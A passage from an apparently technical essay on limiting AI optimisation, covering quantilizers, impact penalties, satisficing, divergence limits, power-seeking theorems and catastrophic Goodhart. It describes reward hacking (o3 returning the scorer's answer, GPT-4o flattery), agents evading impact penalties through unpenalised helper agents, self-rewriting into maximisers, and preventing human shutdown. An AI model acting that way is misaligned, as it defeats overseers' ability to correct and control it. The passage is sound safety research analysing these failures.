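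The test also gave the method a lot of help, because another set of calls to Sonnet counted the violations in every option. The option with the fewest was the baseline action, and the loss counted only violations beyond that number. A designer with such a detector could just tell the agent to pick the option with the fewest violations. The experiment is good evidence that the penalty adjusts as the theory predicts, but it is less informative about whether weak scorers would notice harm that nobody had already labelled.

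A limit on the long-run loss rate also gives little protection against a single irreversible disaster. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses among the 1,000 plans, with a measured impact of 5 for the exploit and 0 for the rest. $\lambda$ starts at 0.5, $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 1%. Each harmless choice lowers $\lambda$ by 0.001, so it falls below 0.2 after about 300 choices and the agent takes the exploit. The loss raises $\lambda$ to about 0.3, and after about another hundred harmless choices the agent takes the exploit again. The loss rate settles at 1%, as the theorem implies, but this is ten times the rate at which random choice would take the exploit.

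For minor, repairable harms this may be acceptable, because each mistake corrects the penalty. But the method detects that a penalty is too low only when something goes wrong. A target of zero would stop the penalty from drifting down, but the penalty would still rise only after a loss. Overman and Bayati accept that their method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions for those.

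Another response is to treat irreversible actions separately. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which cites relative reachability, proposes classifying AI agents' actions by how reversible they are. If a system can identify in advance which actions it can't undo, it doesn't have to take them to learn what harm they cause.

### When the measure misses the harm

In the last row of the table, the exploit has a measured impact of 0, so it beats the best harmless plan by 2 points to 1 whatever the penalty weight $\lambda$. Adjusting $\lambda$ after each loss doesn't help, because the exploit's penalty stays at 0.

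An impact measure can also penalise the wrong changes. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each tonne of waste it releases. Suppose two processes give the same output, but one releases a tonne of poison and the other releases three tonnes of oxygen. The agent will prefer the first because it releases less waste, and raising $\lambda$ strengthens that preference until the plant shuts down. The agent would also have no reason to capture carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so for free, because that would count as a change too.

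Designers can correct some of these errors by weighting the measure. Relative reachability gives every state equal weight, but Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback. Designers can give AUP auxiliary goals that matter, such as handling vases safely. But each correction requires some of the work of specifying values that the approach was meant to avoid, and the learned weights may contain errors.

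The agent's own model of the world is another weak point. Outside a simulation, the agent has to estimate both what it will change and what would have happened otherwise. Naiff and Goel note that it could lower its measured impact by distorting this model instead of acting more carefully. It might also escape some penalties by building another agent to act for it.

The experiments in this field mostly concern damage done on the way to a goal, such as a broken vase or a ruined green pattern. Proxy exploitation needn't do that kind of damage. o3's main fault, for example, was writing a kernel that returned the scorer's own answer instead of computing one, and a penalty for lost options would have been small. GPT-4o's flattery could likewise please a user without removing any of the model's later options. An impact penalty can limit what an agent disturbs while it pursues a proxy, but it does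 not correct the proxy, so a penalty of any size would have left a thumbs-up just as poor a measure of a good answer.

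## The case that limited agents are too weak or do not stay limited

Each of these methods has a setting that controls how strict the limit is: the fraction $q$ for a quantilizer, the coefficient $\beta$ for a matched distribution, and the weight $\lambda$ for an impact penalty. Sceptics argue that no setting makes an agent both safe and useful enough to build, because any limit strict enough to remove most of the danger would also weaken the agent so much that developers would prefer something else. A capable agent might also escape its limit by rewriting itself or by building another agent that has none.

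### How little a few bits of selection buy

Researchers often measure selection in bits, where each bit halves the number of options. Sampling from the best fraction $q$ of a base distribution takes $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. The table shows the resulting gain in proxy score, in standard deviations above the base policy's average, if scores follow a bell curve.

| Fraction $q$ | Bits of selection | Average samples per decision | Average gain in score | Cap on the growth of hidden harm |
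|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 10 | 1.75 | 10 times |
| 1% | 6.6 | 100 | 2.67 | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 1,000 | 3.37 | 1,000 times |
| One in a million | 19.9 | 1,000,000 | 4.95 | 1,000,000 times |

Sampling from the best millionth of actions instead of the best tenth less than triples the gain, but it multiplies both the number of samples needed and the worst-case harm by 100,000.

A related argument is that a quantilizer is like a perfect optimiser that can output only a few bits. A fixed list of 512 plans drawn at random from the base distribution has a probability of over 99% of containing at least one of the best 1% of plans. An optimiser needs only nine bits to pick a plan from that list, so nine bits are enough to do about as well as a 1% quantilizer.

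Conversely, a quantilizer can match an agent whose output is limited to a few bits. Suppose the base distribution consists of random computer programs, with shorter programs more likely. The best nine-bit program then makes up some fixed share of the distribution, and a quantilizer whose $q$ is no larger than that share does at least as well as the program. The two kinds of agent therefore perform equally well, give or take a few bits, so doubts about whether restricting an AI's output would make it safe also apply to quantilizers. For example, ten bits are enough to name any of the 1,000 plans in the earlier example, including the exploit.

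This is a good argument about ability but a weaker one about danger. Its second half depends on a base distribution that favours short programs, and a distribution based on human behaviour does not. A destructive program may be only a few lines long, yet almost nobody would run it. The quantilizer's cap depends on how rarely the base policy takes an action, regardless of how few bits are needed to describe it.

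Improving the base policy may add more ability than selecting harder from it. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, describes a quantilizer built on a language model trained on human text. The designer prompts the model to write what a good person would do about some task, draws many answers and keeps one of the best. Keeping one from the top 1% takes about 100 samples and provides 6.6 bits of selection. The post argues that a bigger model trained for longer would probably gain more for the money, but it gives no measurements, so the comparison is a plausible guess.

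The same post argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model to the extent that it is more powerful. A designer can ask for the plan of an "extremely capable" person, but such a person might invent a useful technology that also makes engineered pandemics easier. Heavy selection also risks picking text that no human would have written, such as the plan of a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist.

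### When a small gain is enough

A reader of the post replied that quantilizers were never meant to be safer than the model they sample from, but to be safer than an agent trained to maximise when the base distribution is safe and the task needs only light filtering.

It's possible to say fairly exactly when that holds. Suppose the base policy solves a task with probability $p$ and causes a disaster with probability $d$. Suppose also that the proxy ranks every solution above every failure, but can't tell which solutions are disastrous. A quantilizer with $q = p$ then solves the task every time, and by the usual cap its chance of disaster is at most

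$$\frac{d}{p}.$$

If an expert would solve the problem in 2% of attempts and cause a disaster in one attempt in a million, the quantilizer always solves it and causes a disaster at most once in 20,000 attempts. That risk would be acceptable for many tasks. But if the expert would succeed only once in a billion attempts, the cap $d/p$ is 1,000, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. A 1% quantilizer would still have a meaningful cap, but it would succeed at most once in ten million attempts, because the cap limits rare successes as much as rare disasters.

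Taylor and colleagues (2016), in a survey of open problems in AI alignment, say the main problem with quantilizers is the difficulty of finding a distribution that is safe to sample from and whose best 1% will probably solve the task. Better base models help if they raise $p$ faster than $d$. Whether they do depends on the task, and $d$ is much harder to measure than $p$.

Developers can reduce the number of samples needed by training a second model to imitate the first one's best answers, then repeating the process. The best tenth of the best tenth is the best hundredth, so three rounds at 10% produce roughly a 0.1% quantilizer. Each round needs only about ten samples for each answer it keeps. However, the cap on harm rises from 10 times the original model's harm after one round to 1,000 times after three. A developer who compares each model only with its predecessor would miss this increase.

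Google DeepMind researchers argue in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that optimising less hard probably isn't worth the lost performance, because it restricts an agent's planning and execution everywhere. They are more hopeful about limiting how far ahead an agent learns to plan, as MONA does, because that leaves its short-term performance intact.

Impact penalties involve a similar trade-off. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that must build a house for its operator while having little impact. Living in the house would affect the operator's career and the local economy, which counts as impact, so the system could lower its penalty by keeping the operator out. If the penalty were weaker, the system might let the operator in, but it might also strip the neighbours' houses for materials. For a goal like curing cancer, nearly all the value lies in the large effects that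 follow from success.

Taylor and colleagues suggest exempting from the impact penalty whatever follows causally from the finished goal, such as someone living in a house the agent was asked to build. They admit this doesn't perfectly separate good effects from bad ones. If the house later collapses because of poor design, that also follows from building it.

### Letting the proxy's quality set the limit

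Much of the dilemma comes from having to choose $q$ without knowing how bad the proxy is. In January 2023 Gillen, an alignment researcher who has worked at MIRI, proposed a form of *soft optimisation* that sets the strength of optimisation according to a measurement of the proxy's reliability.

The agent starts with a learned, uncertain estimate of how valuable each policy is. The designers test the estimate on examples that they kept out of its training, all drawn from ordinary behaviour. The test result limits how wrong the estimate can be on average, and so rules out some of the possible value functions. The agent then looks for the best worst case among those that remain:

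$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{V \in \mathcal{V}}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[V(a)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of value functions that the test has not ruled out.

If the test limits the average distance between proxy and true value, the solution is always a quantilizer, as in Taylor's original proof. Gillen's version instead limits how improbable the true values can be according to the agent's own estimate. The solution then sometimes also leaves out the very top of the ranking, if the estimates there are too noisy. In a toy example with 40 policies, Gillen calculated solutions equivalent to quantilizers ranging from 63% to 2%.

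With this method, the limit could loosen as proxies improve. In the earlier example with evenly spread scores, the best fraction was $\sqrt{2k}$, where $k$ is the largest average hidden cost that the base policy could have. A proxy that made $k$ 100 times smaller would therefore justify selecting from a fraction one-tenth the size.

$k$, the average hidden cost, is hard to measure when rare disasters dominate it. If 10,000 test cases contain no disaster, the designers can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. For a disaster that costs 10,000 units, $k$ could still be as high as 3, and the guarantee is worthless once $k$ reaches 0.5. To show that $k$ is below 0.5 with the same confidence, they would need more than 60,000 cases without a disaster, and they would have to recognise a disaster when they saw one. Gillen acknowledged that people can label only outcomes they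 can evaluate, and that testing on familiar situations gives little evidence about situations that never occur in the data. Gillen also expected the method to limit agents' abilities strongly until there are much better ways to learn human values, and worried that developers would be tempted to bypass it.

Gillen has since said that most of these writings, from before mid-2023, do not represent later views on how difficult alignment is. A January 2025 post, *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, instead compares an extreme plan that exploits a badly specified goal to an overfitted model, which fits its training data in a way that fails on new data. Developers catch overfitting by testing on data they held back. A designer could similarly hold back some of the evidence about what they want, use it only to check the finished plan, and have the agent shut down if the plan fails the check.

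One objection to this is that people want AI systems to find clever, unexpected solutions, and no principle separates these from exploits. Gillen answered that an exploit depends on a difference between the specified goal and the real one, whereas a clever solution would work under both. That seems right as a definition, but in practice the check catches an exploit only if the held-back evidence conflicts with the proxy about that particular plan. Repeated shutdowns are also a drawback in themselves.

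### Satisficing

The agents described so far limit how hard they search. An older idea, which the economist Herbert Simon called *satisficing* in the 1950s, is to let the agent stop at a result that is good enough. A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold, where utility is the number that its goal assigns to an outcome.

Satisficing differs from maximising a goal that has an upper limit. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, considers an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Painting a second car adds nothing, but the AI can always make it slightly more certain that the first one is pink. Because a 99.99% chance has higher expected utility than a 99.9% chance, a maximiser could use enormous resources guarding and rechecking one car. A satisficer that needs only a 95% chance could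 paint the car and stop.

A satisficer could stop once it reaches its threshold, but nothing makes it do so, because a plan with a 99.999999% chance of success also passes. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which would qualify. Whether a satisficer behaves mildly therefore depends on which plans it considers first.

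Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, extended the point to agents that can rewrite themselves. If $U$ is the satisficer's utility, then in general

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a maximiser of } U \text{ exists}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a satisficer of } U \text{ exists}],$$

since a maximiser by definition makes whichever choice gives the highest expected $U$. So if the satisficer can reach its threshold by some complicated plan, it can also reach it by becoming a maximiser and leaving the planning to that. For an agent that can edit its own code, this may be the easier route. The inequality can fail if others punish maximisers, and one reader noted that modest demands provoke less opposition than an attempt to take over the world.

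Another reader gave an example where a satisficer can reach its threshold only by changing itself. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, or 10 if she refuses the 9. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss her expected prize is 8.5, which is below her threshold. If she turned herself into a maximiser, she would refuse the 9 to get the 10, and her expected prize would be 9.

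The example depends on Sally choosing one step at a time. If she chose a complete strategy before the toss and stuck to it, she would plan to refuse the 9 without rewriting herself. But this hardly helps, since she would then act just as a maximiser would.

Other readers objected that Armstrong's satisficer is badly designed, because one whose utility stopped rising at 9 paperclips would gain nothing from an agent that gambles on getting trillions. Armstrong replied that such a satisficer is already a maximiser with a bounded goal, and the pink car shows what that can lead to. The title of the post still claims a little too much, since in most situations a satisficer has no preference for becoming a maximiser, though it has no reason to avoid it either. Arbital calls satisficing reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, meaning that a satisficer can approve of its own way of deciding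 but also approves of others.

### What a quantilizer builds

Taylor's design addresses this by limiting how often a quantilizer takes each action, as well as requiring the action to be good enough, whereas a satisficer has no such limit. Suppose people in the base distribution respond to a task by building a maximiser once in ten million attempts. A 1% quantilizer does so at most once in 100,000 attempts, however high the maximiser would score. Arbital calls this the important idea in quantilization, and incremental progress towards a mild agent that stays mild.

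A quantilizer's protection depends on its base distribution, and a distribution of human actions can include building optimisers. To solve a hard scheduling problem, one engineer in 200 might set up a powerful search program and let it run. If such plans score highest, a 1% quantilizer picks one half the time and a 0.5% quantilizer always does. The risk is greater on demanding tasks, because running a new optimisation is often the normal way to solve them.

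Demski and Garrabrant also argue that a quantilizer has no special reason to pass on the quantilizing when it improves itself or builds a new agent. Its designers chose the fraction $q$ because they distrusted the proxy, but that distrust is not part of its goal. The quantilizer ranks possible successors by proxy score, and a successor that maximises the proxy will usually rank above one that samples from the best 1%, though the base distribution may make both kinds rare.

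A defender can answer that the guarantee already covers successors if the agent quantilizes once, over complete policies. Any harm a successor does then counts as part of the hidden cost of the policy that built it. If the base distribution's average hidden cost is small, policies that build harmful successors must be rare in it, and quantilizing makes them at most $1/q$ times as common. This is correct, so the objection is about whether the average hidden cost is small. To show that it is, the designers have to know how often trusted behaviour leads to a dangerous optimiser and how much harm the optimiser would do. They could learn little about either from records of people doing their jobs, especially if those people never had the means to build such an optimiser.

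An alternative is to build distrust of the proxy into the agent's goal. Gillen's agent looks for the best worst case over many value functions. This gives it a reason to reject a successor that maximises only one of them, because the result would score terribly on another function in the set. But the designers still have to make sure that the set contains such a function.

### Subagents and impact penalties

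An agent with an impact penalty can also delegate. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the satisficer post and co-wrote *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, has pressed this objection against penalties that measure what the agent itself can do. One example is attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals.

Suppose a warehouse robot is rewarded for sorting parcels, and its one auxiliary goal is to stack crates. If it does nothing for now, it could still get at most 900 crates stacked today, including with any machines it might build later. If it builds an obedient helper at once, that maximum rises to 1,000, and AUP penalises it for the difference of 100. But the robot can build the helper to stack crates on request while never letting the day's total exceed 900. The maximum then stays at 900, and the penalty is zero.

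Apart from that rule, the helper sorts parcels as aggressively as it can, with no impact penalty of its own. It might throw other companies' stock into the street to make room. The robot meanwhile stands still. The stepwise baseline never penalises standing still, so the robot gets the reward and no penalty, even though the helper does a great deal of damage.

More auxiliary goals would make the trick harder, since the helper would have to hold the number for each goal steady. A sufficiently powerful helper could presumably do this for thirty goals as easily as for one. Relative reachability has a similar weakness, because it also measures what this particular agent could still bring about.

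One remedy is to measure the state of the world instead of the agent's abilities, as in Armstrong and Levinstein's older proposal. Stock lying in the street would count as impact, whoever threw it there. But the designers would again have to choose which facts to include and use an inaction baseline, which can reward an agent for undoing its own work.

Another remedy is to count everything the agent builds as part of the agent. This requires a definition of what the agent has built, which Arbital shows is hard to give. A thermostat holds a room at a chosen temperature, so installing one already puts a weak optimiser into the world. Forbidding thermostats would severely limit the agent, but allowing them would require a threshold for when such a device becomes too powerful.

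In practice the robot must be able to design a helper stronger than itself and predict the penalty accurately enough to cancel it. No agent in the gridworld or SafeLife experiments could have done anything similar. The objection therefore counts against relying on the same penalty for much stronger systems, but not against the results of those experiments.

The two families might also make up for each other's weaknesses. Only a very thorough search for ways to reduce the penalty would turn up a plan like the helper with a rule about crates, and a quantilizer would rarely choose it if its base distribution consisted of ordinary human plans. Conversely, Gillen suggested using AUP to stop a quantilizer from choosing policies that gain far more power than anyone expected. Arbital also recommends combining low impact with mild optimisation, arguing that an agent that works less hard to minimise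 its impact is less likely to break the measure. Nobody has shown that such a combination gives a guarantee in cases where neither part does alone.

### A theorem about most goals

Earlier work by Turner and others had shown that maximisers tend to stay alive and keep their options open for most of the goals they might have. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends this result to many agents that don't maximise, which seems to undermine the case for milder agents of every kind.

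Suppose a Pac-Man player can either die at once to a ghost or survive and end up with a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. A maximiser chooses death in the two assignments that give death the highest utility and survives in the other four, because swapping death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's turns each assignment that favours death into one that favours survival.

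The theorem turns this counting into a general rule. Let $\theta$ be whatever sets the agent's direction, such as its utility function, and let $p(B \mid \theta)$ be the chance that it brings about an outcome in the set $B$. The agent is *retargetable* from $A$ to $B$ in $n$ ways if, whenever it favours $A$, there are $n$ ways of reshuffling $\theta$ that make it favour $B$, and no two of these reshufflings ever lead to the same result. Then, among all the reshuffled versions $\theta'$ of any given $\theta$,

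$$\#\{\theta' : p(B \mid \theta') > p(A \mid \theta')\} \;\ge\; n \cdot \#\{\theta' : p(B \mid \theta') < p(A \mid \theta')\}.$$

If staying switched on leads to a thousand times as many outcomes as being switched off, then goals that favour staying on outnumber the others by at least a thousand to one.

The proof does not assume that the agent maximises. Turner and Tadepalli show that it covers satisficers, agents that keep the best of several random options, and even agents that minimise their utility. It also covers quantilizers, provided that their base distribution is uniform over the possible outcomes.

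The proof relies on a uniform base distribution because it works by swapping the utilities of two outcomes. When the base distribution is uniform, a quantilizer's choice depends only on how the outcomes rank by utility, so swapping two outcomes' utilities also swaps their chances of selection. This no longer holds if the base distribution favours one outcome over the other.

An agent might have ten possible outcomes to choose from. In one, people switch it off when its task is done, and in the other nine it keeps running. With a uniform base distribution, a 50% quantilizer picks evenly among the five outcomes that best serve its goal, so it keeps running with a probability of at least 80%, whatever that goal is. But choosing at random from all ten would already keep it running 90% of the time, so limiting the agent to behaviour close to this base distribution would not make it safe.

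Suppose the base distribution has the agent switched off 99% of the time, as it might if it came from systems that finish their work and stop. A 10% quantilizer can multiply the remaining 1% by at most ten, so it is switched off at least 90% of the time for every possible goal, including goals that rank being switched off last. Reshuffling the goal never changes which outcome the quantilizer makes most likely, so the theorem doesn't apply. At $q = 1\%$ this guarantee no longer holds, because the nine other outcomes can take up all the probability.

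This is consistent with the earlier point that random behaviour is harmless, because that point concerned random actions rather than randomly chosen outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli note that turning the steering wheel at random is not like driving to a random destination. Random movements usually leave a robot on the floor. An agent that could pick a random destination and reliably get there would need to be very capable, and most destinations require it to keep running.

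The theorem doesn't directly apply to the goals that designers will choose, because it counts reshuffled goals and designers don't pick theirs at random. Turner and Tadepalli also say that it doesn't prove anyone will build a power-seeking AI, and that they don't see how to apply it to some of the more realistic settings, in which the agent can't observe everything and the number of states is infinite.

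They do expect better training methods to make agents more retargetable. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which rewards are rare. DQN, an early deep-learning method, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any of the simple reward schemes they consider, so changing the reward can't get it to go elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later method which explores much better, can probably learn to go wherever it is rewarded for going. On this view, some agents are safe only because they are incompetent, and that protection weakens as they improve. A limit that comes from the base distribution doesn't weaken as the agent improves, as long as the distribution stays the same.

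### Aiming at a level

A satisficer accepts any amount at or above its threshold. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs*, from the SatisfIA research project, describes agents whose goals are constraints, called *aspirations*. For example, an aspiration can require a measured quantity to equal exactly a set level on average.

Suppose someone wants 100 paperclips, and the agent knows one plan that yields 80 and another that yields 180. It can follow the first with 80% probability and the second with 20%, which gives an average of 100. If it also knows plans that yield 60 and 140, it could instead choose between those with equal probability. Several combinations usually meet the target, so the agent can choose the one with the lowest impact or the least gain in power. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends the idea to several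 measures at once.

An aspiration-based agent can use safety criteria to look for the safest option that meets its target, whereas a quantilizer picks at random from its top-ranked options. Turner and Tadepalli's result for agents that consider only expected utility then no longer applies to it. However, its safety depends on those criteria, which can have the same faults as any other impact measure. The target alone excludes little, because a 1% chance of 10,000 paperclips and a 99% chance of none still meets a target of 100 paperclips on average.

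A deeper objection is that a modest goal can still bring an agent into conflict with people. A system that must make a few trillion paperclips, and no more, needs material that people want for other things. If they would shut it down on learning of its plan, it may have to stop them to reach its target, even if it is not a maximiser.

How seriously an agent's goal conflicts with human intervention depends on how likely the agent must be to succeed and how often people would intervene. Suppose people would interrupt a task 5% of the time. An agent that must succeed with a probability of 90% can leave them free to do so, whereas one that must succeed with a probability of 99% can reach its target only by making interruptions less likely. A designer therefore has to set a required probability low enough to leave room for intervention, as well as limiting how much the agent is asked to achieve.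 The designer also has to refuse some tasks, or have other people review the agent's plans before it acts, because pursuing a goal gently does not help if people would object to the goal being achieved.

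## Does staying close to trusted behaviour bound the harm?

Suppose the designers are right to trust a base policy because its expected hidden harm is small. An agent that stays close to it may still do a great deal of harm, depending on how the designers measure closeness.

### Four measures of closeness

Researchers use four main measures of how far a policy $\pi$ is from a base policy $\pi_0$:

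- The *maximum ratio* is the largest factor by which $\pi$ makes any action likelier.
- The *chi-squared divergence*, $\chi^2 = \sum_a (\pi(a)-\pi_0(a))^2/\pi_0(a)$, is the average ratio $\pi(a)/\pi_0(a)$ over the actions $\pi$ takes, minus 1.
- The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio.
- The *total variation distance* is the amount of probability that $\pi$ moves from some actions to others.

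In the example of 1,000 plans, the 10% quantilizer makes 100 plans ten times as likely and drops the rest. Its maximum ratio is 10, its chi-squared divergence is 9, its KL divergence is 2.3 nats and its total variation distance is 0.9. A designer who limits only one of these numbers permits every policy within that limit, and the table shows how much harm the worst of those policies could do.

| Limit | Highest chance of the exploit | Highest expected hidden cost | What the designer must know about hidden costs under the base policy |
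|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum ratio of 10 | 1% | 100 | Their average |
| Chi-squared of 9 | 9.6% | about 960 | Their average and standard deviation |
| KL of 2.3 nats | 43% | about 4,300 | The average of an exponential of the cost |
| Total variation of 0.9 | 90% | about 9,000 | Their average and the largest possible cost |

The first row follows from the proof for quantilizers, which covers any policy that makes no action more than ten times likelier.

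For the chi-squared bound, let $\bar c$ be the average hidden cost under the base policy and $\sigma_c$ its standard deviation. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] - \bar c = \sum_a \frac{\pi(a)-\pi_0(a)}{\sqrt{\pi_0(a)}}\cdot\sqrt{\pi_0(a)}\,\big(c(a)-\bar c\big) \;\le\; \sqrt{\chi^2}\;\sigma_c.$$

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a sum of products is at most the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. In the example, $\bar c$ is 10 and $\sigma_c$ is about 316, so the bound is $10 + 3 \times 316$, or about 960.

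The KL bound reuses the algebra behind the KL-regularised optimum, with the hidden cost in place of the reward. For any positive $\beta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] \;\le\; \beta\left(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{c/\beta}\big]\right).$$

The designer can choose the $\beta$ that gives the lowest bound, which is about 1,500 in the example. But the bound is useful only if the average of $e^{c/\beta}$ is finite for some $\beta$. If hidden costs are heavy-tailed, the average is infinite for every $\beta$.

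A total-variation limit protects least because it ignores how rare an action was. If a designer lets an agent move 10% of its probability, the agent gains most by moving it all from the lowest-scoring plans to the highest-scoring one. In the example, this raises the chance of the exploit from 0.1% to 10.1%. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result that, under a total-variation limit, the policy with the highest expected proxy score raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the proxy, even when the base policy is perfectly trustworthy.

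KL divergence does better, because a policy at a finite KL divergence from the base policy can't take any action that is impossible under the base policy. It restricts rare actions much less. Raising an action's probability from one in a million to 1% requires a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats, and raising it from one in a billion requires about 0.15. The KL divergence less than doubles for an action a thousand times rarer, while the chi-squared divergence rises from about 100 to about 100,000.

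Designers also have to decide whether to limit divergence at each step or over the whole task. KL divergence adds up over steps, so an average of 0.05 nats per token comes to 12.8 nats over 256 tokens. Cohen and colleagues recommend thinking about the total. They trained a language model with a fixed limit on KL divergence over a whole conversation, and it learned to send empty replies. In longer conversations with the same limit, empty replies were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Switching to empty replies had used much of the allowed divergence, and continuing to send them added little.

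The stricter measures can't make a distant policy safe. The chi-squared divergence is always at least $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}} - 1$, so it is at least 22,000 for a policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats from the base policy. The chi-squared bound would allow that policy's expected hidden cost to be 148 standard deviations above the base policy's average.

### Unlimited reward at almost no distance

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that the infinite bound reflects a real problem, not just a weak proof. If a reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

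To gain at least 10 points of reward, for example, pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of scoring above it to $10/t$. Keep the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold as they were. Each outcome above the threshold is worth more than $t$, so together they add at least about 10 points. The cost is roughly

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{10}{t}\,\ln\frac{10/t}{P_0(\text{reward}>t)},$$

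where $P_0$ is the probability under the base policy. The table compares a heavy tail, where $P_0$ is $1/t^3$, with an exponential one, where it is $e^{-t}$.

| Threshold $t$ | New chance of exceeding it | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 nats | 10.0 nats |

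With an exponential tail, rewards above $t$ become rare so quickly that the logarithm grows in proportion to $t$, which cancels the shrinking factor $10/t$. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the penalty approaches zero as $t$ increases.

A chi-squared limit would rule out these heavy-tailed policies, whose chi-squared divergences are about 100,000, ten million and a billion. But it has a similar weakness when the tails are even heavier. If $P_0$ were $1/t^{1.5}$, the reward would have a finite average but infinite variance, and the same construction would drive the chi-squared divergence to zero. A cap on the maximum ratio would still work because it only requires a finite average.

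Kwa and colleagues model the proxy as the true value plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is light-tailed, a policy can gain unlimited proxy reward at vanishing KL divergence from the base policy, while its average true value ends up no higher than the base policy's. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, though the theorem establishes only that the gain is worthless. If the true value is light-tailed in both directions, a tiny KL divergence also prevents its average from falling far. Heavy-tailed hidden costs are more worrying, because the same construction then allows unlimited expected harm at almost no KL divergence.

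Quantilizers can lose their benefit in the same way. Kwa and colleagues also studied sampling from all outputs that score above a threshold, which amounts to quantilizing with a fraction $q$ that shrinks as the threshold rises. When the error in the score is independent of the true value and has a much heavier tail, the average true value falls back to the base policy's as the threshold rises. The cap on harm still holds for any given $q$, but a very small $q$ then loosens the cap without improving the average true value over the base policy's.

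The outcome is much better if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value. The true value of the optimal policy then rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided true value itself has no upper limit. The KL-regularised optimum weights each output by $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ the error. This equals $e^{V/\beta}$ times $e^{X/\beta}$, so when $V$ and $X$ are independent, the error doesn't interfere with selection for true value. If both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the policy at $\beta = 0.1$ gains an average of 10 points in each, so half the apparent gain is real.

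#### Which kind of tail do reward models have?

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with about 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The smaller model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts looked roughly like bell curves. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify, but a chatbot is a more realistic base policy than random tokens.

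Sampling rarely reaches extreme values, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that the Starling reward model would score highly. The best sequence scored only about 2.2 and was extremely improbable under the trusted policy. An agent exploiting the reward model by using this sequence 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward, despite a large KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the trusted policy.

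This is mildly reassuring evidence about two models. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it. Kwa and colleagues also think future rewards may be heavy-tailed, as financial returns already are. Clipping the reward prevents the problem, but a trading agent with clipped rewards would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

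They doubt that the proxy's error is independent of true value in practice, and the weaker assumption that the error averages zero at every level of true value may not be enough. In one of their examples, true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for options more than one point from the average, but has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 for those within one point. This error is light-tailed and meets the weaker assumption, yet the top scores come almost entirely from mediocre options, and no amount of selection raises the average true value above 1.

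The theorem proves that the bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, the reward and the divergence will more likely both grow, so the policy could still really improve. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target. An agent trained that way could sacrifice the quality of its ordinary answers to produce rare answers with ever more extreme errors, and once those errors are large enough, doing so nearly always increases its reward.

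### When a proxy stops tracking the goal

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the observation that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true objective in the behaviour they have in mind. It defines a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Proxy exploitation occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

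In one simulation, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic, and the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. Among human drivers, higher average speeds correlate with shorter commutes. The optimised policy parks a car on the slip road so that nobody can join the motorway. Traffic on the motorway speeds up, but the drivers behind the parked car never arrive. Human drivers almost never block the slip road, so the correlation in their driving did not reveal this failure.

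The definition excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies. In the example of 1,000 plans, the correlation is about −0.16 with the original exploit, because that one high-scoring plan does so much harm. The correlation is about 0.61 with the milder exploit, which causes 10 units of harm.

Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a lower bound on true improvement. Let $\hat G$ be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy and $G$ its gain in true reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

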